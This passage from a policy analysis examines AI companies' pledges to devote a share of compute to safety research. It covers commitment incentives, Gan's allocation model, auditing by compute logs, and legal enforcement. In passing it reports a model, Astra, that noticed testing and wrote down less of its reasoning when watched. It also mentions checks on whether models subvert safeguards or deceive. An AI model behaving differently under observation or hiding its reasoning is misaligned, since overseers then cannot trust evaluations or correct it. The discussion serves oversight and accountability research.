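Listing the spending that counts helped, but only where someone kept the list up to date. US regulators had to narrow "quality improvement" eleven years after the rule took effect, and the Indian ministry has revised its rules several times. The definition of AI safety research would probably need revision more often, because the field changes faster than hospital care. A list offers little protection if the company subject to the rule revises the list itself, as OpenAI did in 2024.

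In India, reported corporate social responsibility (CSR) spending produced real results in schools even without an external audit. But outsiders can see what happens in schools, and a charity can complain if it never receives its money. Nobody outside an AI company can see whether an experiment took place, so checking its safety spending would depend more on an audit.

Averaging over several years is useful when spending is uneven, but the method matters a great deal when a company grows quickly. The insurance rule averages spending and premiums over the same three years. The Indian rule compares this year's spending with the average profit of the previous three years. When profits grow by a few percent a year, the two methods give similar results. The invented company from the discussion of OpenAI's wording had 1, 3, 9 and 27 units of compute in successive years. Under the Indian method,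 a 20 percent share in the fourth year would be calculated from the average of 1, 3 and 9. It would come to 0.87 units, or only 3.2 percent of the company's compute that year.

Under the insurance method, the company would owe 20 percent of its total compute over the second, third and fourth years, or 7.8 of 39 units. It could still give nothing in the first two of those years and 29 percent in the last. Adding a yearly minimum to the average, such as 10 percent, would prevent that and still leave the company some room to plan.

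## Theory and models: which share, and whether a share is the right target

US insurers and large Indian companies spend a fixed share because the law requires it. A company that has only made a pledge has to be willing to keep it when the spending is due, and there are general reasons to expect that willingness to fade.

### Why a promised share tends to shrink

A company gets much of the benefit of a pledge when it announces it, for example in recruiting researchers, and bears the cost later. At that later date it gains from keeping the pledge only if

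R > n(v − w)

where n is the number of units of compute it promised, v is what a unit would earn in its best other use, w is what a unit of safety work is worth to the company, and R is the damage from breaking its word. Suppose it promised 20 units, safety work is worth 1 per unit, and breaking the pledge would cost it 30. If a unit earns 2 elsewhere, keeping the pledge costs 20, so the company keeps it. If a chip shortage raises v to 3, keeping the pledge costs 40, and the company breaks it without having changed its mind about safety research.

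A company that pledges a share of its current compute to safety gives up more value to customers as it grows. In Gan's model of how an AI company should divide its chips, the value that customers get from a fixed share of compute rises by about 5.5 percent a month even if the models don't improve, so it doubles in about a year. OpenAI's pledge is a share of a fixed base, so it becomes easier to meet as the company grows. Scarcity of compute therefore explains the refusals of 2023 and 2024 better than it would explain a miss in 2027.

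The argument fails if the company comes to need the safety work for its own products, which raises w, or if its researchers would leave over a broken promise, which raises R. It also fails if the company has already given the chips to someone else.

Competition adds to the pressure. A company that moves chips out of capabilities research falls behind its rivals, who benefit from any reduction in risk without giving up chips of their own. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for dropping its pledge to pause development if its models far outstripped safety research. One executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them, according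 to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). Neither was a share pledge, but a company could use the same excuse to weaken or drop one.

The strength of this excuse depends on how far the company would fall behind. In Gan's model, halving the share of compute for capabilities research delays the end of an 18-month programme by about four months. By the same formula, a company that raised safety from 5 to 20 percent of its compute by cutting capabilities research from 50 to 35 percent would finish about two months late. A rival a few weeks behind could then overtake it. But ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese companies six to seven months behind American ones. It also argues that giving up a large share of compute sets a company back less than people expect, because each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more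 compute. The argument from rivals is therefore strongest between leading American companies, and much weaker as an objection to a rule that binds them all.

Rivals may also copy a pledge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice won them over. He says those companies then take more interest in it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the tactic but worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic. A generous compute budget should appeal to safety researchers, but they can compare offers only if companies disclose the figures.

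An agreement to match one another's pledges would remove the excuse, but it carries legal risk. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that US antitrust law could treat coordinated commitments to slow capability development as competitors agreeing to restrict output. An agreement only to spend more on safety might look less suspicious, although the chips would still have to be taken from research or customers.

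If a company classifies its own work, the real share can also shrink while the reported share stays the same. Suppose it has promised 25 units for safety, and it has 10 units of work that are clearly safety research and 20 that are arguable. It can report 25 by counting 15 of the arguable units. If it later cuts the clear safety research to 5 units, it can still report 25 by counting all 20. None of these decisions has to be dishonest, and Dean and Larsen warn that companies could misclassify capabilities compute without explicit deception. The argument depends on a lot of work being arguable, and it fails if someone with no stake in the result sets the definition in advance. A company may also choose not to stretch its definition, and Anthropic's 6 percent is a modest figure.

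Even with an impartial classifier, the share would be subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to raise it. Managers who have to reach 20 percent can reword the aims of existing projects so that they qualify, or approve a safety experiment far larger than necessary. This matters only if rewards or penalties depend on the share and inflating it is easier than doing the work.

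### Where the proposed numbers come from

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for at least one-third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, according to Gan's summary. Bengio and Hinton are prominent researchers, so the call carries weight as a statement of priorities, but one-third is harder to defend as an estimate of how much safety research is needed. That would require knowing how much risk additional safety research removes, and whether that amount is the same when safety gets 10 percent of the budget as when it gets 30 percent.

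A one-third rule would have required Anthropic to spend about $2 billion on safety compute in the first half of 2026, roughly five times what its one-week estimate implies. Safety researchers might not be able to use that much well within a year or two, so the rule would probably need to start gradually or include an exception for a lack of good proposals, as the genome programme's did. The proposal also counts safety and ethical use together, so a company could reach one-third while spending much less than that on controlling dangerous models.

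The 25 percent proposal has a more explicit derivation. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ptd (2026) proposes that companies commit to devoting 25 percent of compute to safety once models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into one score. The share would then rise with further capability. The 25 percent figure is the midpoint of a lower-bound estimate that safety accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a nuclear plant's capital cost.

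The 205 appears to come from comparing the damage done by Chernobyl and by an AI attack. ptd estimates $700 billion for Chernobyl and $3 billion to $6 billion for arguably the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The strongest public model at the time scored 169. If danger doubles with every 5 points, an AI attack would match Chernobyl after about seven doublings, at a score between 203 and 208.

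Both halves of the derivation are weak. Nuclear safety spending mostly buys equipment and procedures for hazards that engineers understand, so it resembles spending on safeguards more than on research. The amount also largely results from safety standards, since engineers work out what a reactor needs to meet them and the cost follows. Copying the percentage without the standards therefore leaves out what makes the plant safe.

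The figure of 205 depends on one disaster from each field and on the assumption about doubling, which ptd calls heavily simplified and inaccurate. If danger doubled every 10 points instead, the same reasoning would give about 242. The point at which AI could do as much damage as Chernobyl also seems late to start research meant to prevent such damage.

ptd readily admits that 25 percent is "obviously, not enough" at that level, and defends it as something companies might actually accept, which could set a precedent for stricter rules. This is a better argument than the nuclear analogy. A precedent takes time to establish, though, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the record score at 174, held by Claude Fable 5.2. If the record rose by 10 points a year, the commitment would take effect in about three years, and at 20 points a year in about a year and a half.

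The AI Futures Project bases its cap on the delay it would cause. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean the point at which AI systems improve their successors so fast that progress accelerates sharply.

A simple calculation gives a similar figure. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure, capabilities take 66 percent of compute. If a company cut that share to 15 percent, it would have as much compute for capabilities as before once its total compute had grown 4.4-fold. That takes about 13 months if the total doubles every six months. It takes about 19 if the total doubles every nine months, which is how fast Bogaart and colleagues say the world's additions of AI computing capacity are doubling.

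The delay depends on compute mattering more than anything else. Researchers with fewer chips would probably choose their experiments more carefully, which would shorten the delay, and a company that starts with 50 percent in capabilities has less to cut than one that starts with 66 percent. Dean and Larsen think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up a more durable policy. The cap also sets no minimum for safety research. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, partly because governments may regulate badly.

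### Gan's model, step by step

Gan instead starts from a limit on what customers may lose, then calculates how to use the chips to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI. The model covers one company from when AI can automate programming to when AI outperforms top human experts. With no change of policy, this period lasts 18 months.

All compute goes to one of three uses:

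x + s + i = 1

Here x is the share of compute for capabilities research, s the share for safety research, and i the share for serving customers. The shares start at 50, 5 and 45 percent, and total compute doubles every six months.

The rate of progress in capabilities is proportional to the square root of research compute, so halving that compute slows progress to about 71 percent of its previous rate. More capable models also speed up research, making it ten times faster by the end of the period.

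Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, at a monthly rate of

σ × [½ + ½√(s ÷ 0.05)]

where σ is the rate at the starting share of 5 percent. The first half stands for what a company learns without dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns. Quadrupling the safety share from 5 to 20 percent doubles that half, so total learning rises by only 50 percent.

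The danger in any month is

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

The term h is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use for a month. The term k is the danger of each step up in capability, however long it takes. Slower progress means more months of exposure to h but the same number of steps. Both dangers shrink as knowledge accumulates, and halve each time S rises by about 0.69. If H is the danger added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is

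P = 1 − e^(−H)

At the starting point P is 75 percent, a judgment that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project.

Two constraints keep the company from moving every chip to safety. It may not reach any level of capability more than 12 months late, since a rival could overtake it. Customers may not lose more than 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. That value grows with the square root of the number of chips serving customers, so each further chip taken from them reduces it by more than the one before.

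Extra compute for safety can come from serving customers or from capabilities research. Taking a percentage point of compute from research reduces danger by 25 percent more than taking it from customers, because it also gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. But it delays the final model, and customers' access to it, by about 0.11 months.

The size of that loss depends on whether customers could use the chips that research no longer needs once the period ends. If they could use all of them, delay causes a large loss, and taking compute from customers loses less than taking it from research. If they could use none of them, taking it from research loses less. The two losses are equal if customers end up with 63.5 percent of compute.

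### What different shares achieve in the model

The table shows the probability of catastrophe when all the extra safety compute comes from customers' share and capabilities research stays at 50 percent. Gan reports the first three rows. The last two come from putting a constant 20 or 25 percent into Gan's equations, which breaks the 11.5 percent limit.

| Safety share of compute | Loss to customers | Probability of catastrophe |
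|---|---|---|
| 5 percent throughout | None | 75% |
| 14.8 percent throughout | 11.5% | 58% |
| Over a third at first, falling to 5 percent halfway to the final capability | 11.5% | 51% |
| 20 percent throughout | 18% | 51% |
| 25 percent throughout | 25% | 46% |

If capabilities research uses 50 percent of compute and safety research uses 25 percent, safety research accounts for one-third of all research compute. So ptd's proposal and the call by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues can amount to the same allocation, at least for compute.

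Spending early lowers the probability to 51 percent, and customers lose less than two-thirds of what they lose under a constant 20 percent share. Knowledge gained early protects against nearly all the danger still to come, and customers lose less from an early cut because the company has less compute and weaker models to serve them with at that stage. If the initial probability is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the early schedule lowers it to 14 percent.

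In Gan's model, delaying safety spending is worse for both safety and customers, even if the average share stays the same. If a company gives safety 25 percent for nine months and then 5 percent for the next nine, the probability of a bad outcome is about 58 percent and customers lose about 7 percent of their services. If the smaller share comes first, the probability is about 62 percent and customers lose about 18 percent. Waiting would be the better choice only if the productivity of safety research more than tripled over the period, and even that might not be enough.

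Letting the company also cut capabilities research lowers the 51 percent by at most 0.9 points. Such cuts make more difference when the limit on customers' losses is looser. At three times the limit, the best schedule leaves 36 percent without research cuts and 28 to 34 percent with them, depending on how much compute customers could use afterwards.

Gan also tests, across 13 versions of the technology, whether a regulator could safely fix a constant share before knowing how well safety research works. In the ten versions where safety work does not also advance capabilities, the fixed share comes within 0.3 points of the best choice possible with full knowledge. Where safety work does advance capabilities, a regulator who doesn't know this can lose about 6 points. These results give some support to pledging a plain percentage, and they make the boundary between safety and capabilities research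 more important than the exact number.

### What drives the fall from 75 to 51 percent

The most influential assumption is how productive safety research is. Gan set this rate so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability from 75 to 40 percent. The 40 percent is also the AI Futures Project's judgment, but it was made for a regime in which companies must show that their models are safe, and Gan chose to treat it as the effect of a pause. A model that assumes a year of safety work removes almost two-thirds of the danger will naturally show that more safety compute helps a lot.

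Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the period does, reasoning that a top-level AI still under control can help control its successors. When Gan drops that assumption in one test, the probability of catastrophe under the fixed rule is above 99 percent.

The answer to who should give up chips is especially sensitive to assumptions. It shifts to capabilities research if research takes more than 64 percent of compute, and would also shift that way if customers valued additional services less. In the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that extra safety compute there should come from capabilities research. But that 73 percent includes free users and some safety work, so the true research share could be below 64 percent.

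The model leaves out the problems that have made OpenAI's pledge hard to judge. It assumes that a regulator can see how the company uses its compute and can enforce the shares, and that the company has no interests of its own. It accounts for rivals only through the 12-month deadline.

These results all come from one working paper by one economist. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and reports having checked all the output. The probabilities are useful for comparing spending schedules within the model, but not as forecasts. The case for spending early is the strongest result because it follows mainly from the idea that knowledge lasts, though Gan's main version assumes that knowledge keeps its full value as AI models change.

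### Promising an input or promising a result

Since spending on safety does not show that a model is safe, many critics of share pledges prefer commitments tied to what a model can do. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes commitments of this kind. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must have specified protections in place or delay the model. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company must ensure that consumers have no easy way to make it do so. People who disagree about how soon such models will arrive can still agree on the rule.

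Another alternative is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In November 2026, OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to some of its internal systems, partly to complement its own safety cases. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards and that models have not attempted subversion inside the company. A spending figure could not establish either of these claims.

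Defenders of a share can answer that nobody yet knows how to test such claims well. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's model Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers said they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A rule about results gives little guidance when the tests are inconclusive, but a company can provide compute for better tests this quarter. A share also lets outsiders compare companies of very different sizes and see what each is willing to give up.

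Critics can accept that research needs compute and still doubt that a percentage is the right measure. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, concedes that companies' if-then commitments are often vague and poorly justified. He regards them as first versions and suggests that critics ask how often companies revise them, and whether companies list the important open questions and eventually resolve them. Applying these tests to safety research would reveal more than counting the chips it used, although someone would have to judge whether a question was really resolved.

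Companies also drop commitments about results, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and made future trust harder, but credits it for announcing the change in advance. A company would find it hard to drop a published rule of this kind unnoticed, while a safety share can fall for years if nobody publishes the figures. Regularly publishing the share would remove much of this advantage of public rules over secret budgets.

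A promise tied to a capability threshold can stop a release, while a promised share of spending can fund research that has no product attached. ptd's proposal combines them by making a capability level trigger a spending share. Its main weakness is timing. ptd cites an estimate that AI will outperform top experts at a score of 210, which is the point at which Gan's 18 months end. A commitment triggered at 205 would therefore begin near the end of that period. In Gan's early schedule, the safety share returns to its 5 percent minimum at the halfway point, before the commitment would begin.

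## How a share could be audited and enforced

A company can redefine what counts as safety work, or keep its figures secret, because outsiders cannot see how it uses its chips. Verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD) would give an independent auditor access to records of that use. Lifland argued for VCAD on November 10, 2026, and Dean and Larsen published a procedure for it a week later. All three mainly want to verify limits on capabilities research, but an auditor could use the same records to check how much compute goes to safety.

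### From a log entry to a percentage

The company begins by logging every job that runs on its chips. Dean and Larsen sort jobs into four types: research and development, inference for customers, inference inside the company, and monitoring. Each entry gives the GPU-hours, chip type, time window, and the person or account responsible. For inference and monitoring, the log also records the model and the number of tokens, the small units of text a model processes. For research, it instead records the code and datasets, and links to any further jobs or AI agents the job started. If an agent launched the job, the entry links back to that agent, so an auditor can trace an experiment that no person started directly.

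One entry in their sample log records a job run by a user called rlopez, which used 12,400 GPU-hours on GB200 chips. Its files are called "evals.py" and "rl-envs-v2", which suggests that the job tested a model in simulated tasks. The numbers that follow are hypothetical.

The GB200 is newer and faster than the H100, so the company first converts the job to a common unit, such as the work an H100 does in an hour. If one GB200 does the work of 2.5 H100s, the job comes to 31,000 H100-equivalent hours. If the company had 310 million such hours available over two weeks, the job used 0.01 percent of them.

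Converting between chip types matters most when safety researchers get the worst hardware, as one member of OpenAI's Superalignment team said they did. Suppose a company has 100 old chips and 100 new ones that are 2.5 times as fast, and its safety team uses 20 of the old ones. The team has 10 percent of the chips but only 5.7 percent of the computing power. No single conversion ratio is correct for every task, because a new chip may speed up some kinds of work more than others. Dean and Larsen therefore propose that companies publish the ratios they use. Outsiders could not do the conversion for Anthropic because, according to Tom's Hardware, it runs four families of chips and gives no percentage split between them.

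Next, AI systems and people classify the job. The code, the data and the linked jobs are better evidence of whether the work is safety research than a name its owner chose, such as "evals.py". Counting rules can also change behavior. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) looks for ways to count compute that are practical and hard to game, and that don't discourage responsible risk management. If every test counted as capabilities research, for example, a company close to a cap would have a reason to test less.

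Suppose the classifiers decide that rlopez's job has minimal effects on capabilities. The company adds it to its other non-capabilities research, which totals 12.4 million hours, or 4 percent of all compute. It also estimates how much of its compute was idle, including spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in service. Then it publishes the totals, its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.

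If the company also describes 30 non-capabilities projects, sampled in proportion to compute, rlopez's job has about a 7 percent chance of appearing in a given report. If 5 percent of the compute in this category were mislabelled, the sample would have a 79 percent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. Readers would still have to recognise the mistake from a short description, which is one reason to have an auditor who can read the code.

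A company could misreport its share by mislabelling work or by leaving compute out of its log. According to Lifland, the auditor has to verify that the company used the logged compute as it claims, and that it has no other compute. To check how the compute was used, an auditor could sample entries from the log, read the code and question the people who ran the jobs. To check for unlogged compute, the auditor could compare the log with purchase records and electricity use.

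In an audit of a safety pledge, checking which compute is labeled as safety work matters more than checking that the log is complete. If the log missed a fifth of the company's compute, none of it used for safety, a true share of 4 percent would appear as 5 percent, but the choice of what to label as safety work can change the figure much more.

### What an error of 6 percent means for a small share

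Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown in AI development, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to misreport. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even with those incentives. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal, so the estimate is best read as an informed guess.

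How much a 6 percent error matters depends on what it is a percentage of. In the table, the error is assumed to be 6 percentage points of all compute, in either direction.

| Reported share of all compute | Range of the true share | Error relative to the reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, 60% | 54% to 66% | 10% |
| Safety research, 20% | 14% to 26% | 30% |
| Safety research, 4% | 0% to 10% | 150% |

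An error of this size would not matter much for a 15 percent cap on capabilities research, since a company that reported 60 percent would clearly be over it. But if a company reported 4 percent for safety, the true share could be anywhere from zero to 10 percent. An auditor could still conclude that this company had missed a 20 percent target. Confirming that a company had met the target would be much harder, because one that reported exactly 20 percent might have spent only 14, and it would have to report at least 26 percent for the auditor to be sure.

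If the error is instead 6 percent of each reported figure, a 60 percent capabilities share could be anything from 56.4 to 63.6 percent, and a 4 percent safety share anything from about 3.8 to 4.2 percent. The safety range is probably too narrow, because a misclassified job moves from one category to another. Six percent of the capabilities share is 3.6 percentage points. If that much capabilities research were counted as safety, it would account for nearly all of the reported 4 percent.

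An auditor can reduce this problem by checking the safety category separately. If the auditor draws 30 jobs from it, again in proportion to compute, and finds that 3 do not belong there, the best estimate of the safety share is 3.6 percent instead of 4. The usual statistical margin runs from about 2.9 to 3.9 percent, which is far more precise than plus or minus 6 points. This estimate assumes that the auditor judges every job correctly. The check would also miss safety research filed under other headings, but a company trying to meet a pledge has little reason to leave its safety work out.

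The basic method may also be good enough for a voluntary safety pledge, which puts less pressure on a company than a cap does. A company that falls a few points short of its pledge can reassign some chips to safety work, whereas one that a cap forces to cut capabilities research from 66 to 15 percent of compute must give up most of its research programme. Dean and Larsen also expect that a formal disclosure would prompt a lot of internal checking, because the chief executive and the board would want to be sure they were not lying. That seems plausible if a false statement has consequences for them.

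*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that verifying only broad totals, such as the split between training and inference, would not be enough to detect secret AI development, and calls for tamper-resistant evidence of individual workloads. But it assumes that the two sides are hostile states with the best hacking capabilities in the world. A pledge by an American company probably doesn't need that much protection, because an auditor can interview the company's staff and, if the contract allows it, take a dispute to court.

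### Trade secrets, cost and customer privacy

Companies can object that an audit would expose their research. A November 2026 review of Anthropic gives some idea of how much evidence they might withhold from the public. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used internal data and staff interviews to examine whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

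Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying that the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

This defence is reasonable for research methods but much weaker for a safety share. A rival could learn nothing about how to train a better model from Anthropic's published figure of 6 percent. Reports every two weeks could reveal more, such as when a large training run began. A company could avoid this by giving the two-weekly figures to the auditor and publishing only a quarterly average.

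Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but less necessary than verification. That may be true of a legal limit, since a regulator can act on a confidential report. But for a public pledge, at least the percentage and the auditor's opinion of it need to be published, or outsiders still can't tell whether the pledge was met. METR's contract with Anthropic included a useful safeguard that allowed METR to disclose that the company had removed material, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on that material.

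Fist and colleagues consider the commercial and geopolitical concerns manageable, partly because the leading companies probably already know most of the industry's general technical measures. They want companies to publish far more about automated AI research, but they oppose requiring this by law, except for information about managing risk. A safety share arguably may or may not count as such information.

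The AI Futures Project would have auditors check that companies publish their safety research, so trade secrets are a bigger problem for its plan. It would exempt some code in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask the auditors for further redactions case by case. The auditors would have full access to the original records and would be told to make sure that any advance in capabilities became public.

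The cost of an audit depends heavily on how strict the proof has to be. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that produces a mathematical proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. Producing the proofs took about 72 times as much work per GPU as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). At the lower figure, proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7 percent to the cost of serving customers, and proving every reply would be infeasible. Checking a proof takes far less work, about 17 seconds for a request of 1,024 tokens.

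Even if a proof of this kind were free, it would not settle a dispute over a safety share, because it identifies the model but not the purpose of the work. VCAD relies on ordinary logs, which should cost far less. Companies that share chips among many teams probably already keep much of this information to schedule jobs. Skilled auditors would probably cost more than the logs. Anthropic gave METR data over about 11 weeks for its review, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Auditors who had to approve a report every two weeks would need to work inside the company almost permanently.

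Some customers pay for zero data retention, which means the AI company does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. Dean and Larsen would log the number of tokens for these customers but no transcripts. An auditor could count the compute without reading anyone's messages, though it would be harder to confirm that the traffic came from customers. That problem is serious for a cap but minor for a safety pledge, because serving customers does not count toward the safety share.

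A more technical option is to check workloads inside the data centre and release only information that both sides agreed on beforehand. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes equipment that would do this. In principle, it could use existing components and work with existing AI chips. It would need guards and inspections to make sure it was wired correctly, which seems excessive for a voluntary pledge but might suit a legal minimum.

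### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for money or access may hesitate to criticise it. Chan and Huamani report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. A company could withdraw both after a critical report. Donations may also be too small to pay for permanent auditing of several companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* who would pay for the evaluators' work, and argued that they need a viable business model.

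An auditor also needs employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account and said it was committed to working with external assessors. Whoever is right, an audit contract should specify which records the auditor may see and which employees it may contact, so that everyone knows what the company allows.

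The best way to protect an auditor's independence is to not let the company choose the auditor. A regulator could appoint the auditor and charge the company for the work. Lifland would ideally like governments to support the audits. The AI Futures Project suggests that interviews with whistleblowers, and legal protection for them, might be enough to verify some allocations if the penalties for lying were harsh. That would be much cheaper, but it depends on employees knowing the company's total compute.

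### Which laws reach a share of spending

An auditor can establish that a company missed its target but cannot force the company to respond. None of the existing legal routes in the table requires a company to spend a share of its compute on safety, though under several of them a company could face penalties for making a false statement about that share.

| Route | What it reaches | Main limitation |
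|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published promise | The company decides what its safety framework contains |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published promise | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's audit law | A published promise | An auditor can check a share only if the company has stated one |
| Consumer-protection law | A published promise | The statement has to matter to customers |
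| Securities law | A published promise or figure | The statement has to matter to investors |
| Conditions from state attorneys general | Neither at present | Officials need something the company wants |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Neither | Voluntary |

SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires major AI companies to publish and follow frameworks for preventing catastrophic risks, and it prohibits misleading statements about their compliance. A safety share would become enforceable under these rules if the company wrote it into its framework. OpenAI made its 2023 pledge in a blog post, before it had such a framework, so the law does not make that pledge a legal duty. Dean and Larsen propose publishing compute allocations first in the framework and then, as soon as possible, through a channel with real liability.

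The first public complaint under SB 53 suggests how a dispute over a pledge might go. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had classified as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that this classification required safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

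OpenAI answered that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and said it believed this model could not. It conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report published with the model. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

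A dispute over a compute share could follow the same course. The phrase "20% of the compute we've secured to date" has at least four readings, and OpenAI gave the pledge a broader meaning in a later letter. If a company can explain later what an unclear promise meant, prosecutors will struggle to prove a breach. A promise that names the total, the yearly amount and the qualifying work would leave much less room for reinterpretation.

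Companies may also change their frameworks. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the law's standard very low because a company essentially has to adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it, "changing it as needed". A company that expected to miss its share could therefore remove the pledge from its framework first, though it would have to do so publicly.

The penalties are small compared with the value of the compute. Nolan reports that SB 53 fines could run into millions of dollars. If a company with a quarterly compute bill as large as Anthropic's recent $9.9 billion promised 20 percent to safety but delivered 10, it would free $990 million of compute for other uses every quarter. Embarrassment and the risk of losing staff would probably deter it more than the fine.

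New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law and would cover a pledged share under the same condition. An audit law such as Illinois's could add an outside check on whether a company follows its own plan. But if the plan didn't mention compute for safety research, the company could pass such an audit while devoting very little compute to that research.

Consumer-protection law also covers statements made outside a safety framework, such as blog posts. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices, and states have similar laws. A false report, such as "we used 20 percent of our compute for safety last year", would be easier to challenge than a promise, because a company can break a promise without having lied when it made it. Mira Murati reportedly said that OpenAI's commitment had never been realistic. Her remark would be relevant if someone could prove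 that she made it and that OpenAI's leaders had thought so in July 2023. A regulator would also have to show that the claim mattered to customers. Probably few people choose a chatbot because of its maker's research budget, though some businesses might.

Securities law became more relevant to Anthropic when its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Investors can sue over a false statement that was important to their decisions, but a misstated safety share might not qualify. If Anthropic had reported using 6 percent of its research compute for safety in the first half of 2026 when the truth was 4 percent, the difference would have been about $120 million, against revenue of $16.3 billion. Shareholders might even welcome lower spending on safety. They could show harm more easily if the company had hidden a risk that later caused an expensive accident. At best, securities law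 would protect investors from a false report of the safety share, without requiring the company to raise it.

State attorneys general can ask for more than the general law requires when a company needs their consent. In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed OpenAI to restructure after it accepted conditions that mainly concern who controls the company and what powers its safety committee has. The announced conditions set no minimum share for safety, though the officials could have asked for one, or for a yearly report on the 20 percent pledge. They had more influence at that moment than the senators who had written to Altman the year before.

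The White House accord, which President Trump presented in late September 2026, encouraged AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC. The accord is voluntary, and its reported terms do not specify a share of compute for safety. A company could ask such an auditor to check its pledge, but it could also limit the audit to other subjects.

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks of using their models internally, and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would extend incident reporting to unreleased models. Fist and colleagues describe no duty in either bill to report the share of spending that goes to safety, although confidential reports to a government department would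 be a convenient place to include it.

A company could sign a private contract to provide a university or nonprofit with a stated number of chip-hours of compute every quarter. The recipient would notice a shortfall at once and could sue, which an internal safety team cannot realistically do. If the contract promised a percentage instead of a quantity, the recipient would also need an audited figure for the company's total compute. Outsiders may not be able to study a company's most advanced models, so such a contract could not replace all of the company's internal safety research.

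### Adoption by early December 2026

No company or government appears to have adopted VCAD in the few weeks since Lifland proposed it. The closest precedent is the September estimate of 6 percent in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to its own risk assessors' access, and have them monitor figures of this kind. If they regularly confirmed the safety share under a fixed definition, the result would be close to what Dean and Larsen describe.

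*AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that in November OpenAI published the perplexity of its models over time and called on other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so a lower score is better. Publishing it could help outsiders follow how fast models improve, but it would not show how much compute a company gives to safety.

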